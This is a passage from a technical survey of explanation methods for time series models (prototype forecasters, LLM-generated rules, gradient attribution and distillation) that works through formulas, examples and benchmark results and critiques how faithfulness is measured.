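A prototype for rain stands for a single outcome, but a power company needs a whole curve, such as the electricity load for every quarter of an hour tomorrow. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoTS*, gave each prototype its own curve. Their system contains no language model. It takes the recent load together with weather and calendar information, including tomorrow's weather forecast, and compresses everything into one vector Z. Each prototype has a position μᵢ, which the system compares with Z, and a curve pᵢ. The forecast is a weighted average of the curves:

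Ŷ = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−d(Z, μᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(Z, μⱼ)),

and d is the distance between two vectors. Suppose tomorrow is 70% "workday" and 30% "summer", and the two curves stand at 0.4 and 1.2 at 3 p.m. The forecast for 3 p.m. is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.64. If an engineer asks why the curve peaks in the afternoon, the answer is that the summer curve does.

Using few prototypes gives poor forecasts, but using many makes the curves hard to tell apart, so Peng and colleagues arrange the prototypes in a tree. Training starts with about six broad prototypes and then splits each into children, whose weights are multiplied by the parent's. If "holiday" has a weight of 0.6 and its child "Spring Festival" gets half of that, the Spring Festival curve makes up 30% of the forecast. To choose further splits, the program finds the prototypes that were active on the days with the largest average errors.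 An extra term in the loss favors forecasts that rely on a few prototypes.

A reader can follow every step of the arithmetic from the weights to the forecast, but the weights come from a neural network that mixes 22 weather and calendar variables. Peng and colleagues named the prototypes by looking at when each was active. A high weight on "summer" could reflect the temperature, the date or both, and finding out would require changing one while keeping the other fixed. The curves can also take any shape during training and, unlike TimeXL's prototypes, don't correspond to real days that an engineer could look up.

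On synthetic load data for four regions, ProtoTS had an average absolute error of 0.106, against 0.134 for TiDE, the best of eight competitors. On electricity prices in five markets, its error was 0.218, against 0.238 for the best competitor. ProtoTS therefore provided explanations without losing accuracy, though the prototypes may not account for much of the gain. Replacing the tree with a flat list raised the error on the load data only from 0.106 to 0.110. Removing the layer that filters out irrelevant input raised it to 0.143, and that layer is in the part of the network that the curves don't explain.

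Peng and colleagues also asked 24 people to work out facts about the input, such as the season, from a forecast and its explanation. Participants were right 77% of the time with ProtoTS, 64% with TFT, which displays attention weights, and 62% with N-BEATSx, which splits a forecast into components. ProtoTS scored 73 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and the others scored 30 and 39. These results are good evidence that people can read the curves, but weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful, because participants may have recognized a summer day from the forecast itself.

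As with ProSeNet, users can edit the prototypes. Peng and colleagues split the Spring Festival prototype in two because they thought people behave differently before and during the holiday. One new curve stayed active throughout the period, while the other began on the first day of the lunar year and grew stronger each day. The squared error for the festival fell from 0.099 to 0.090, averaged over five training runs. They did not compare this with splitting another prototype, so the extra curve may have helped regardless of the reasoning behind it. The data cover only three years, and the test period probably includes a single festival. Synthetic data also cannot confirm their account of families staying at home in the evenings.

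They acknowledge that the method suits regular daily and seasonal patterns. An irregular series would need many more prototypes, which would make the explanation harder to follow. This seriously limits the method's use for share prices, and perhaps for data from intensive-care patients.

### Turning prototypes into rules

People who look at a few typical curves still have to work out which differences matter. Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues, in *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations*, used GPT-5.1 to put these differences into words. The predictor is MiniRocket, a fast time series classifier that is not a language model. For each class that MiniRocket predicts, a clustering program picks three real series from the training data. GPT-5.1 receives them as labelled line plots and writes a few rules per class.

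Martí-Pérez and colleagues tested the rules by forward simulation, in which a person or a model uses an explanation to predict the classifier's output on new series. An answer counts as correct if it matches MiniRocket's prediction, even if that prediction is wrong. They first tested GPT-5.1 itself, then 20 computer science graduates, who each worked on one dataset with the plots alone and on the other with plots and rules. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with MiniRocket.

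| Dataset | GPT-5.1, plots only | GPT-5.1, rules | People, plots only | People, plots and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinatown | 70 | 97 | 79.8 | 93.0 |
| UMD | 38 | 92 | not tested | not tested |
| ECG200 | 70 | 67 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| SonyAIBORobotSurface1 | 58 | 57 | not tested | not tested |

Rules helped a great deal when the classes differed in one clear place. In the Chinatown dataset, series in one class start near zero and those in the other start higher, and GPT-5.1 stated this difference with a threshold. The heartbeats in ECG200 differ in several subtle ways. The rules for them mention a "sharp upward step" and a series that "tends to drift downward", and participants complained that such wording was too vague for borderline cases.

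In the heartbeat results, people's confidence rose from 2.7 to 4.1 on a five-point scale with the rules, while their accuracy rose by about two percentage points. Martí-Pérez and colleagues note that such explanations could promote overconfidence where the stakes are high. The rise in confidence is large, but each condition had only ten participants, so the small gain in accuracy may be due to chance.

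GPT-5.1 has no access to MiniRocket's computations. It describes how a handful of curves differ, and MiniRocket may separate the classes by another feature that correlates with the one in the rule. The 97% on Chinatown therefore measures fidelity. One could test faithfulness by raising only the early readings of a series above the rule's threshold and checking whether MiniRocket's prediction changes. On ECG200, GPT-5.1 wrote noticeably different rules on each run although the classifier stayed the same, which is a further reason to doubt that the rules are faithful.

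### Which predictor the prototypes explain

All four systems offer typical cases, or rules drawn from them, as reasons for a prediction, but they explain different predictors.

| System | What makes the prediction | What the cases or rules explain |
|---|---|---|
| TimeXL | Prototype encoder averaged with GPT-4o | The encoder's share |
| TimeCAP | Encoder averaged with GPT-4 | GPT-4's share, if its choice of case is faithful |
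| ProtoTS | Weighted average of prototype curves | The step from weights to forecast |
| Verbal rules | MiniRocket | MiniRocket's outputs, as far as the rules reproduce them |

TimeXL comes closest to explaining a language model through prototypes, because its phrase similarities are computed from BERT vectors, but they don't explain why BERT gives two phrases similar vectors. None of the four methods attaches prototypes to the output of a larger language model such as GPT-2 or Llama. In a system that feeds patches to a frozen model, doing so would mean replacing the final layer with a set of stored days and computing the forecast from how similar the model's output is to each of them.

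The distances to the prototypes might be hard to use. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-2's layers push all vectors into a narrow cone, so a rainy day and a dry one could be almost equally close to every prototype. Training would have to spread the vectors out again. Even then, the stored days would not explain how GPT-2 itself processes the data.

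## Gradient attribution on time series models, 2025–2026

Gradients pass through every layer of a model, so unlike prototypes they can in principle trace a forecast back through a frozen GPT-2 or Llama to the input readings. But researchers have tested gradient attribution almost entirely on small classifiers and on forecasters without a language model, and their results conflict.

### Obstacles in language models

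When a language model reads a series as digits, a researcher can take gradients only with respect to the digits' embedding vectors. *GrAInS* (2025), a paper on steering language models, computes attributions for ordinary text this way. Each entry of a vector gets its own attribution, so the researcher has to combine them into one score per token. Adding them up keeps the sign, which shows whether the token raised or lowered the output, while taking their Euclidean norm loses it.

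Integrated gradients also needs a path from a baseline to the digit's vector, and the points along a straight path don't correspond to any token. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) warns that gradients at such points can give wrong attributions. It chooses the points differently and starts the path from the vector of the mask token, which stands for a hidden word. The tests covered sentiment and question answering, so it is unclear whether the method works on digits.

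Some time series foundation models have a similar problem. According to *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025), standard gradient-based attacks are impractical on Chronos because it puts values into bins, while TimesFM has continuous outputs and allows them. Explaining a prediction only requires scoring the existing series, not finding an altered one as an attack does, so gradients with respect to the bins' vectors can still be used for Chronos. However, they are as hard to interpret as those for digits.

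Gradient attribution is also harder for forecasts, because it requires a single number to differentiate. A forecast of hourly pressure for the next day, with four digits per hour, contains 96 digits, and the model assigns probabilities to each digit's possible values. The model also samples each digit before predicting the next, and ordinary gradients can't pass through random sampling. An attribution for the pressure at 2 a.m. therefore treats the digits for 1 a.m. as fixed, even though the model generated them from the same input readings.

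Forecasters that output numbers directly also need a target to differentiate. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses half the sum of the squared forecasts. Suppose the forecast is 3 for each of two hours, and a slightly higher input reading would raise one hour's forecast and lower the other's by the same amount. The effects cancel in the sum, so the gradient for that reading is zero even though the reading changes the shape of the forecast.

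*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) is one of very few studies that apply gradient attribution directly to a language-model forecaster. It examines LLaMA-3.2 continuing number series, including one from the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion. For the next value, the model spread its probability in a bell shape over about 20 number tokens. The gradient for one of those tokens, even the correct one, misses changes in the rest of the distribution. A score that covers the whole vocabulary gives too little weight to early readings, probably because so many irrelevant tokens dilute it. The paper recommends a version called Temperature Scope, which concentrates on the part of the distribution that matters for the forecast. This settles which quantity to take the gradient of for one step, but explaining a full day's forecast would require many such calculations and a way to combine them.

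Closed models provide no gradients. An explainer can compute gradients on a student model that imitates the closed model, but those gradients describe the student rather than the closed model.

### A path that keeps parts of the series intact

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) adapts integrated gradients to time series. The usual baseline is a series of zeros, so the straight path from the baseline to the input scales all the readings by the same factor. If humidity over four hours is 0, 1, 2 and 3 units above average, it is 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 at the halfway point. The rise keeps its shape along the path, so the gradients don't measure how the model would respond if the last reading stopped fitting the earlier ones. The scaled-down series may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the gradients there may mean little.

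TIMING holds randomly chosen stretches of the series at their actual values while the rest rises from zero. A mask M contains 1 for each reading that rises and 0 for each reading that stays fixed. The points on the path are

z(α) = α(M ⊙ x) + (1 − M) ⊙ x,

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item and α goes from 0 to 1. The attribution of a reading is its value times its average gradient over the masks in which it rises. TIMING draws a new mask at each point on the path instead of repeating the whole calculation for every mask, so one explanation takes about 0.04 seconds.

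The rain score max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ is humidity and x₂ is how fast the pressure is falling, illustrates the change. When both inputs are 1 and the baseline is (0, 0), ordinary integrated gradients gives each input 0.5. Now suppose that x₂ is held at 1 on half of the paths while x₁ rises. The gradient is 1 all along those paths, so x₁ gets 1 on them and 0.5 on the others, which averages to 0.75. By the same argument, x₂ also gets 0.75.

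The attributions now add up to 1.5, although the score rose by only 1. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that TIMING does not satisfy completeness, the property that attributions sum to the change in output. They regard this as a trade-off for comparing the input with many baselines at once. Without completeness, however, a developer can no longer detect an inaccurate calculation by checking the total.

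### Positive and negative effects that cancel

Jang and colleagues show that the usual deletion test can penalize a correct method because it removes the highest-ranked readings all at once. Suppose one reading raises a patient's predicted risk of death by 0.3, another lowers it by 0.3, and two minor readings each raise it by 0.1. A method that correctly ranks the two strong readings highest will seem to have failed, because deleting both leaves the predicted risk unchanged. A method that wrongly ranks the two minor readings highest will score better, because deleting them lowers the predicted risk by 0.2.

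Their alternative, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), deletes readings one at a time in order of importance and adds up the changes:

CPD = Σₖ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁.

Here xₖ is the series after k deletions, F gives the probability of each class, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes over the classes. If we count only the risk of death, the correct method now scores 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2.

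The table shows results for using MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records, to predict deaths. ExtremalMask fits a mask to each input, and TimeX++ trains a separate network to produce explanations.

| Method | Predictions unchanged after deleting 10% of readings (lower is better) | CPD over 50 deletions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ranked by signed score | 85.5% | 0.248 |
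| Integrated gradients, ranked by size | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| ExtremalMask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

The two rows for integrated gradients use the same attributions in a different order. Ranking by signed score first deletes the readings that support the prediction. This change alone moves integrated gradients from an ordinary result to the best one on the older measure, which is strong evidence that the measure gives higher scores for agreement in direction as well as for importance.

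The evidence for TIMING itself is weaker. Its lead over ordinary integrated gradients on the intensive-care data was about the size of the standard error (0.021), and it almost disappeared (0.177 against 0.172) when deleted readings were replaced with the average instead of zero. The gain was much larger on boiler data, where CPD rose from 0.752 to 1.578. On an artificial dataset where the researchers knew which readings carried the signal, TIMING's recall was only 0.434, against 0.851 for ContraLSP, another mask method, though low recall may reflect the model rather than the explanation. Jang and colleagues also warn that a method could inflate its CPD by alternating positive and negative readings. Their main tests used a one-layer recurrent network, which is much smaller than GPT-2.

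For patients who died, TIMING assigned the highest attribution to lactate, which doctors associate with mortality. This makes the explanation plausible, but it would be unfaithful if the model had relied on a different measurement.

### Attribution to frequencies, trend and season

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) notes that gradient methods score each reading independently and produce heat maps with no temporal structure. Such a map may be of little use even if it is faithful. For example, a doctor looking at a pulse recording cares how often the wave repeats, which no single reading can show.

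Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, attribute predictions to such features directly, with a method called Cross-domain Integrated Gradients. The user picks a transform T that rewrites the series as a list of features z, such as the strengths of its frequencies, and that has an inverse T⁻¹ for turning the features back into the series. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (zᵢ − ẑᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(T⁻¹(ẑ + α(z − ẑ))) / ∂zᵢ] dα,

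where ẑ is the baseline in terms of the features. Frequencies involve complex numbers, for which the method uses twice the real part of the corresponding product. The model still receives an ordinary series and needs no retraining, and the attributions still add up to the change in output.

Suppose a model subtracts yesterday's temperature, 10 degrees, from today's, 14 degrees. With a baseline of zero, ordinary integrated gradients assigns −10 to yesterday and 14 to today. If T turns the two readings into their average and their difference, the average gets 0 and the difference gets 4. Both attributions are correct, but the second describes the model much more clearly.

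Kechris and colleagues tested the method on a small hand-built network with one filter for slow waves and another for fast ones. The map of individual readings highlighted points at regular intervals, which revealed little about the filters. The frequency map correctly assigned all the attribution to 1 Hz for a slow wave and to 4 Hz for a fast one.

They then applied it to a model that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. In one recording, where the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, it attributed the estimate to the heart's frequency and to double that frequency. In another, where the error was 26.78 beats per minute, it attributed the estimate to frequencies unrelated to the heart, such as those from arm movement. Such an explanation could warn a user about a wrong estimate. However, the researchers knew the true heart rate, and a user who doesn't would need another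 way to tell the heart's frequencies from the others.

Deleting the 3% of frequencies with the highest attribution changed the heart-rate estimate by 66.39 beats per minute on average, while deleting the top 3% of single readings changed it by 10.13. This comparison favours frequencies, because deleting one frequency alters every reading in the recording. A fairer test, on a seizure detector, compared deletions of single components of the same kind from a brain recording. Deleting the component with the highest attribution changed the predicted seizure probability by 0.177, while deleting a random component changed it by 0.0083.

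The test on TimesFM, a time series foundation model, is the closest to language-model forecasting. Kechris and colleagues gave the model a series it had not trained on, with an exponential trend and a repeating season, and split the input into those two parts. For the next step, the trend contributed 7.5 units to the forecast and the season −1.96, both close to the true values. Further ahead, the error grew from 0.2 to 2.14. The trend's contribution was off by 21% and the season's by 5.1%, so they concluded that TimesFM gives the trend too little weight.

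This is a useful lead for a developer, but it rests on one series. The split also assumes that the credit for the input's trend is the model's forecast of the trend. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* lists TimesFM among the models that rescale each series by its own average and spread. A steeper trend increases the spread, so it can also change how the model handles the season. The baseline then affects how the credit is divided between trend and season. A direct check would be to steepen the trend without changing the season and see whether the long-range forecast falls further short.

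Kechris and colleagues warn that if the user chooses a poor transform, the resulting map can look clean but mislead. For instance, a map with only trend and seasonal components can't show that one faulty reading caused the forecast.

*FreqLens* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecaster that learns a set of frequencies during training and computes a separate contribution from each one it selects. On hourly traffic data, all five training runs found cycles close to 24 and 12 hours. The contributions sum exactly to the periodic part of the forecast, and computing them doesn't require choosing a baseline. But the final forecast is a weighted average of that part and the output of a second network, which receives the whole input. The second network could also learn the daily cycle, so the contribution of the 24-hour frequency may be only part of the cycle's effect.

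### Conflicting tests of faithfulness

In *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026) compared ten attribution methods on models that use a person's history to predict whether they will keep watching a video or which film they will choose next. They ranked the events in each history by attribution, divided them into groups of 5%, and deleted one group at a time. They then correlated each group's average attribution with the predicted probability after its deletion. A faithful method should give a correlation close to −1, because deleting the most important events should lower the probability most.

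| Method and model | Videos, 100 events | Videos, 1,000 events | Films, 200 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, convolutional network | −0.972 | −0.908 | −0.952 |
| Attention tracing, plain Transformer | +0.930 | +0.178 | −0.951 |
| Attention tracing, SASRec | +0.375 | +0.142 | −0.032 |
| Attention tracing, BERT4Rec | −0.746 | −0.529 | −0.944 |
| Attention weighted by gradients, plain Transformer | −0.825 | −0.308 | −0.986 |

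Attention tracing follows attention weights back through the layers. On the shorter video histories, a plain Transformer gave the highest attention weights to the events whose deletion lowered the probability least, so an explanation based on attention would have identified the wrong events as important. On films, attention tracing with the same type of model did almost as well as possible. Integrated gradients was consistent across all three datasets.

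Pandey and colleagues recommend gradient methods on this evidence. But they report integrated gradients only for the convolutional network, which slides filters along the history, and attention tracing only for Transformers, so the difference between the two methods' results could come partly from the models. The benchmark ran only one gradient-based method on Transformers, the architecture language models use. That method, attention weighted by gradients, did poorly on the longest histories with the plain Transformer.

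A method could also score well and still be wrong for many individuals, because Pandey and colleagues averaged the probabilities over all the test histories before computing the correlations. They measured the effect of deletions on a second network, which they had trained on histories with missing events so that it could handle deletions. If the two networks rely on different events, a faithful explanation of the first network can get a poor score.

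In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) tested several attribution methods on one time series foundation model, MOMENT. They replaced each method's highest-ranked readings with the average value. A forecast step passed if it changed by at least a set amount, and by clearly more than when they replaced random or low-ranked readings. The table gives the percentage of steps that passed.

| Dataset | Random scores | Attention | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP (replaces parts of the input) | Semantic flow (NVExplain) |
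|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 88.9 |
| Flu | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 67.1 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 96.3 |

Integrated gradients had the best pass rate on flu but a lower one than attention on weather. Another measure from the same study reverses the order on weather. Replacing the readings that integrated gradients ranked highest changed the forecast by 0.048 more than replacing those it ranked lowest. For attention the difference was −0.005, so its ranking was no better than chance. A developer who compared only pass rates would therefore wrongly choose attention for weather.

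The high scores for semantic flow need a closer look. Li and colleagues slide the input window forward one step at a time and measure how far MOMENT's internal vector moves, which gives a distance m for each step. The score of lag j (the reading j steps back) for forecast step h is

S(j, h) = Σₐ mₜ₋₁₋ₐ × exp(−a/sₕ), for a from 0 to j − 1,

where sₕ is larger for more distant forecast steps. No distance can be negative, so the total can only grow as j increases. The formula would therefore rank the oldest readings highest, whatever the input and whatever the model. Yet Li and colleagues' map for weather gives most of the credit to recent readings. The map seems to come from a different calculation, so the formula can't explain why semantic flow passed on 96.3% of steps for weather, and it is unclear whether the ranking reflects anything beyond the age of the readings.

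NVExplain also includes a version that fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs, as LIME does. Li and colleagues suggest it for models that can be accessed only through an interface, because it can work from predictions alone. It passed on 96.8% of steps for ETTh1 but only 50.6% for flu, where a weighted sum probably doesn't match the model's behaviour.

### Masks fitted to the model's own output

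Zheng and colleagues built IB-Forecast, a forecaster that selects which parts of its input to use. It rescales each quantity by its average and spread, subtracts a learned daily cycle, and cuts what remains into patches. A small network then opens or closes a gate for each patch, and the model forecasts from the open patches alone before adding the daily cycle back. A closed gate means the model treats that patch as following the usual pattern. Training limits how many gates can open. IB-Forecast uses only 14 to 20% of the patches, and its average squared error over five datasets was 0.344, compared with 0.343 for the best conventional forecaster.

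The paper compares the gates with other explanations of the same model. Its fidelity score is how far the forecast moves when the top-ranked readings are deleted, minus how far it moves when only those readings are kept. Fidelity here describes how one model responds to fewer inputs, rather than how closely a surrogate matches it.

| Explanation | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's own gates | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
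| Deleting one patch at a time | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.703 |
| TIMING, best of three settings | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.771 |
| TIMING, default settings | 0.404 | 0.450 | 0.771 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.768 |
| Dynamask | 0.310 | 0.216 | 0.389 |
| ExtremalMask | 0.292 | 0.148 | 0.260 |

With its default settings, TIMING did worse than ordinary integrated gradients on two of the three datasets, although Jang and colleagues had found that its settings made little difference. The defaults suit intensive-care records of 48 steps, and they hold too much of the series fixed on a window of 96 steps. Deleting one patch at a time, which needs no gradients, did better than every gradient method on ETTh1 and ETTm1. It had the advantage of running on the real model, while the gradient methods needed a softened version whose gates could be partly open.

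Dynamask and ExtremalMask adjust a mask for each input until the forecast from the remaining readings matches the original forecast. The fidelity score measures much the same match, so Zheng and colleagues call these methods "near-oracles on fidelity metrics by construction". A high score would show that the adjustment had worked, but the mask could still be a poor explanation. Suppose humidity adds 0.3 to a rain score, wind subtracts 0.3 and pressure adds 0.1. A mask that keeps only pressure reproduces the score of 0.1 but leaves out the two strongest influences.

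Jang and colleagues' results for intensive care show this advantage. Deleting the top-ranked 20% of readings at once lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.234 with ExtremalMask and 0.001 with integrated gradients. Integrated gradients did better than ExtremalMask on CPD, which adds up the separate changes in the prediction.

In Zheng and colleagues' table, however, the fitted masks come last despite their advantage by construction. The researchers found that more optimization would not have helped, and they suggest that a search on one input can't recover the selection the model learned over its whole training. The softened gates might also explain the low score, though integrated gradients used them too and scored much higher.

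IB-Forecast's gates have a similar advantage, because the test deletes a patch by resetting it to the usual pattern, as a closed gate does, and deletes as many patches as there are open gates. Zheng and colleagues also ran a test without deletions, on artificial series in which they had planted short pulses that affect the future. In finding these pulses, the gates had a slightly higher AUROC than deleting one patch at a time (0.912 against 0.891) but a lower average precision (0.471 against 0.711).

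Closed patches can still affect the forecast. The network that sets the gates takes every patch as input, so changing a closed patch can open or close another. The average and spread also depend on all the readings. The open patches are therefore a reliable list of the detailed evidence that the final step used, but not of everything that influenced the forecast.

### Credit for an input that makes no difference

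*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) contains a proof that gradients can credit an input that makes no difference on realistic data. Suppose the second of two readings is always δ times the first, so x₂ = δx₁. The proof compares two forecasters:

f(x) = βx₂

g(x) = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁).

The term in brackets is zero for every real input, so f and g make the same forecasts. But the gradient with respect to x₁ is zero for f and −γδ for g. In the paper's experiment, plain gradients, integrated gradients and two variants all assigned x₁ zero attribution under f and nonzero attribution under g.

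The table shows this calculation for β = γ = 1, δ = 2 and the input (1, 2), using integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Forecast if the first sensor fails and reads 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| g | 2 | −2 | 4 | 4 |

The paper is about global explanations, which average over many inputs, but the problem also affects explanations of single predictions. The gradient of g is −γδ at every point, including every real input, so a heat map for any one day contains the same credit. A better path would not help, because the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 2) already stays on realistic data, where x₂ is twice x₁. The problem arises because each gradient measures the effect of changing one reading while the other stays fixed, which never happens in these data.

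Whether it is a mistake to credit x₁ depends on what the user wants to know. The last column shows that g does use x₁, and integrated gradients reveals this. An engineer worried about a faulty sensor needs that information. It is less useful to a meteorologist asking what in today's weather led to the forecast, because on any real day the contribution of x₁ cancels part of the contribution of x₂.

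Under the paper's own standard, an input gets no credit if it adds nothing once the others are known, which rules out x₁. But x₁ also determines x₂, so x₂ adds nothing either, and the forecast is left without any cause. The paper nevertheless treats x₂ as the true cause. It considers the most promising methods to be those that replace a deleted reading with a value that is realistic given the other readings. The three such methods it tested correctly gave x₁ no credit under g, but two of them also gave it none in a different example where it did affect the forecast.

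Readings in a time series are often closely related, though rarely exactly. Suppose x₂ differs from 2x₁ by about 0.01 on a typical day. The forecasts of f and g then differ by about 0.01, which is too little for training to distinguish them reliably, but their credit to x₁ still differs by 2. Two forecasters that are equally accurate and almost always agree can therefore have very different heat maps. Each map may be faithful to its own model, but neither is reliable evidence about the weather. Training the model several times from different random starts and comparing the maps would show how much they depend on chance.

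In some language-model forecasters, one input is determined exactly by another. Time-LLM's prompt lists the minimum, maximum and median of the same series that the model receives as patches, so the two always agree on real inputs. A gradient with respect to the stated maximum holds the series fixed, so it measures how the forecast responds to a prompt that contradicts the series. A developer who wants to know how a higher peak would affect the forecast has to raise both the peak in the series and the maximum in the prompt.

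## Students trained to explain, 2025–2026

Distillation trains a second model on the first one's outputs, so it can offer an explanation when the first model's gradients are unavailable. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used the word for four different procedures, one of which does not produce an explanation by itself.

| Procedure | What the training loss penalizes | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
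| Fitting a readable model to a black box | Differences between the black box's outputs for the real series and for a simplified copy | Concepts that affect the black box |
| Training on written reasons | Low probabilities for the words of the teacher's reasons | Text |
| Matching importance scores | Differences between the teacher's and the student's scores for each part of a series | A small model that relies on similar parts |
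| Compression | Differences between the two models' internal vectors or outputs | A faster model |

### Concepts that a black box responds to

LIME fits a new weighted sum for every prediction it explains. Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, instead train one explainer for a whole dataset. Its encoder turns a series x into a list of concepts, most of them switched off, and its decoder rebuilds the series from the few that remain. A rebuilt temperature record might consist of a daily cycle and a sudden drop at the end. If f is the black box and x̃ the rebuilt series, training minimizes

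L = ‖x − x̃‖² + η · (number of active concepts) + ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² + αL_consistency + λL_counterfactual.

The first term keeps the copy close to the original, and the second keeps the explanation short. The third keeps the black box's output nearly the same for the copy and the original. To compute the consistency term, the program combines concepts from different series, decodes the mixture and checks that the encoder recovers it. The counterfactual term uses the black box's outputs to make changes to the same concept more similar to each other than to changes in other concepts.

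To explain a forecast, a user switches off a concept, decodes what is left and sends the altered series to the black box. The black box still makes every prediction, so TimeSAE is mainly a way to test how those predictions change when the input changes realistically. The concepts have no names, so someone has to collect series that contain a known pattern and see which concepts respond to it.

Oublal and colleagues prove that the method ranks two concepts correctly if its errors are less than half the difference between their true effects. For example, if one concept raises a forecast by 3 units and another raises it by 1, the ranking is correct as long as both errors are below 1. On artificial series whose components they could change directly, the estimated and true effects had a rank correlation of 0.94.

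They also tested TimeSAE on two recent time series foundation models, Chronos 2 and Toto. The table shows how much the output changed after they removed the concepts or readings that each method marked as relevant. TimeX++ is the mask method that did poorly in Jang and colleagues' intensive-care test.

| Black box and data | TimeX++ | TimeSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos 2, electricity transformers (ETTh1) | 1.68 | 2.05 |
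| Chronos 2, body positions of long jumpers | 1.61 | 1.99 |
| Toto, electricity transformers (ETTh1) | 1.63 | 1.98 |
| Toto, body positions of long jumpers | 1.57 | 1.92 |

TimeSAE led in every row, but the score compares the model's output for the altered copy with its output for the original series, so it also includes error from the copying itself. Suppose a model forecasts 20 for the original and 18 for the copy, and switching off a concept leaves the forecast at 18. The score is (20 − 18)² = 4, although the concept had no effect. The third term of the loss keeps this error small during training, so the error probably doesn't account for TimeSAE's whole lead. Comparing the outputs for the altered and unaltered copies would remove it from the score.

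Once trained, the explainer needs only the black box's inputs and outputs. Oublal and colleagues describe the method as a whole this way, but training with ordinary gradient descent also requires the black box's gradients for the third term. A closed model does not supply these gradients, so a developer would have to estimate them from many extra queries.

### Students that rely on the same parts of a series

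Two classifiers can be equally accurate but depend on different readings in a time series. Ordinary distillation does little to prevent this because it trains the student only to match the teacher's class probabilities. *Learning to Reason* (Hewa Dehigahawattage, Nandakishor and Palaniswami, 2026) adds a second requirement, called Temporal Saliency Distillation, that the student's prediction depend on each stretch of the series to the same degree as the teacher's.

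They measure dependence by swapping in the same stretch from a series of another class. If X is the original and X̃ the altered series, the importance of the stretch is

S = Σ_c P(c | X) log [P(c | X) / P(c | X̃)],

where the sum runs over the classes c. S is zero if the swap changes nothing. They soften the probabilities with a temperature of 8, divide each model's scores by its own average, and train the student on

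L = L_class + β Σ ℓ(S_teacher / μ_teacher, S_student / μ_student),

where ℓ penalizes differences and each μ is an average score. With 50 stretches per series, each model has to process 51 versions of every training example.

In the main experiment, the teacher was an LSTM with 812,008 parameters and the student had 1,480. Averaged over 28 datasets, the student's area under the precision–recall curve was 65.5% without a teacher, 69.1% with ordinary distillation and 76.1% with the importance scores. Hewa Dehigahawattage and colleagues then drew heat maps of both models with four attribution methods on seven datasets. The new student's maps were closer to the teacher's than an ordinary student's were in 27 of 28 comparisons. One of the four methods, occlusion, measures much the same thing as the training loss, so its agreement was expected, and the three gradient methods are better evidence.

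The teacher and student can have similar maps and still respond in opposite ways, because S doesn't show whether a probability rose or fell. Suppose both models give rain a probability of 0.5, and swapping the afternoon's humidity raises the teacher's probability to 0.7 but lowers the student's to 0.3. S is 0.087 for both. The classification loss discourages such reversals but doesn't rule them out.

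None of the teachers was a language model. The method needs only class probabilities, so it should work on a language-model classifier that outputs them, although 51 queries per series would take a lot of compute with a large model.

### Compression without an explanation

TimeKD, which a team presented in *Efficient Multivariate Time Series Forecasting via Calibrated Language Models with Privileged Knowledge Distillation* (2025), uses a language model as a teacher and then does without it. During training the teacher's prompts include the values to be forecast. A small student sees only the past, and its loss has roughly the form

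L = L_forecast + λ₁L_correlation + λ₂L_feature,

where the last two terms penalize differences between the models' internal correlations and vectors.

TimeKD's student forecasts faster than a system that has to run a language model each time. The student is a smaller neural network but no easier to interpret, and matching the teacher's vectors doesn't explain what those vectors mean. To learn why TimeKD predicted a peak, an engineer would have to apply gradients or another method to the student.

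### A student that describes and does not predict

Training on written reasons uses the same loss as ordinary language-model training. For a teacher's reason with words r₁, r₂ and so on, the student minimizes

L = −Σⱼ log P(rⱼ | input, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁).

If the teacher wrote "rising", the penalty is 0.69 when the student gave that word a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 when it gave 0.9. The formula does not include the student's own prediction, so a student can learn to write exactly like its teacher even if its reasons don't influence what it predicts.

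The smallest experiment of this kind avoids that problem by having no prediction at all. Boileau, Helluy and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Time Series Foundation Models*, generated 200 artificial series from the rule

r_t = r_{t−1} + κ(r̄ − r_{t−1}) + u_t, with r₀ = 0.

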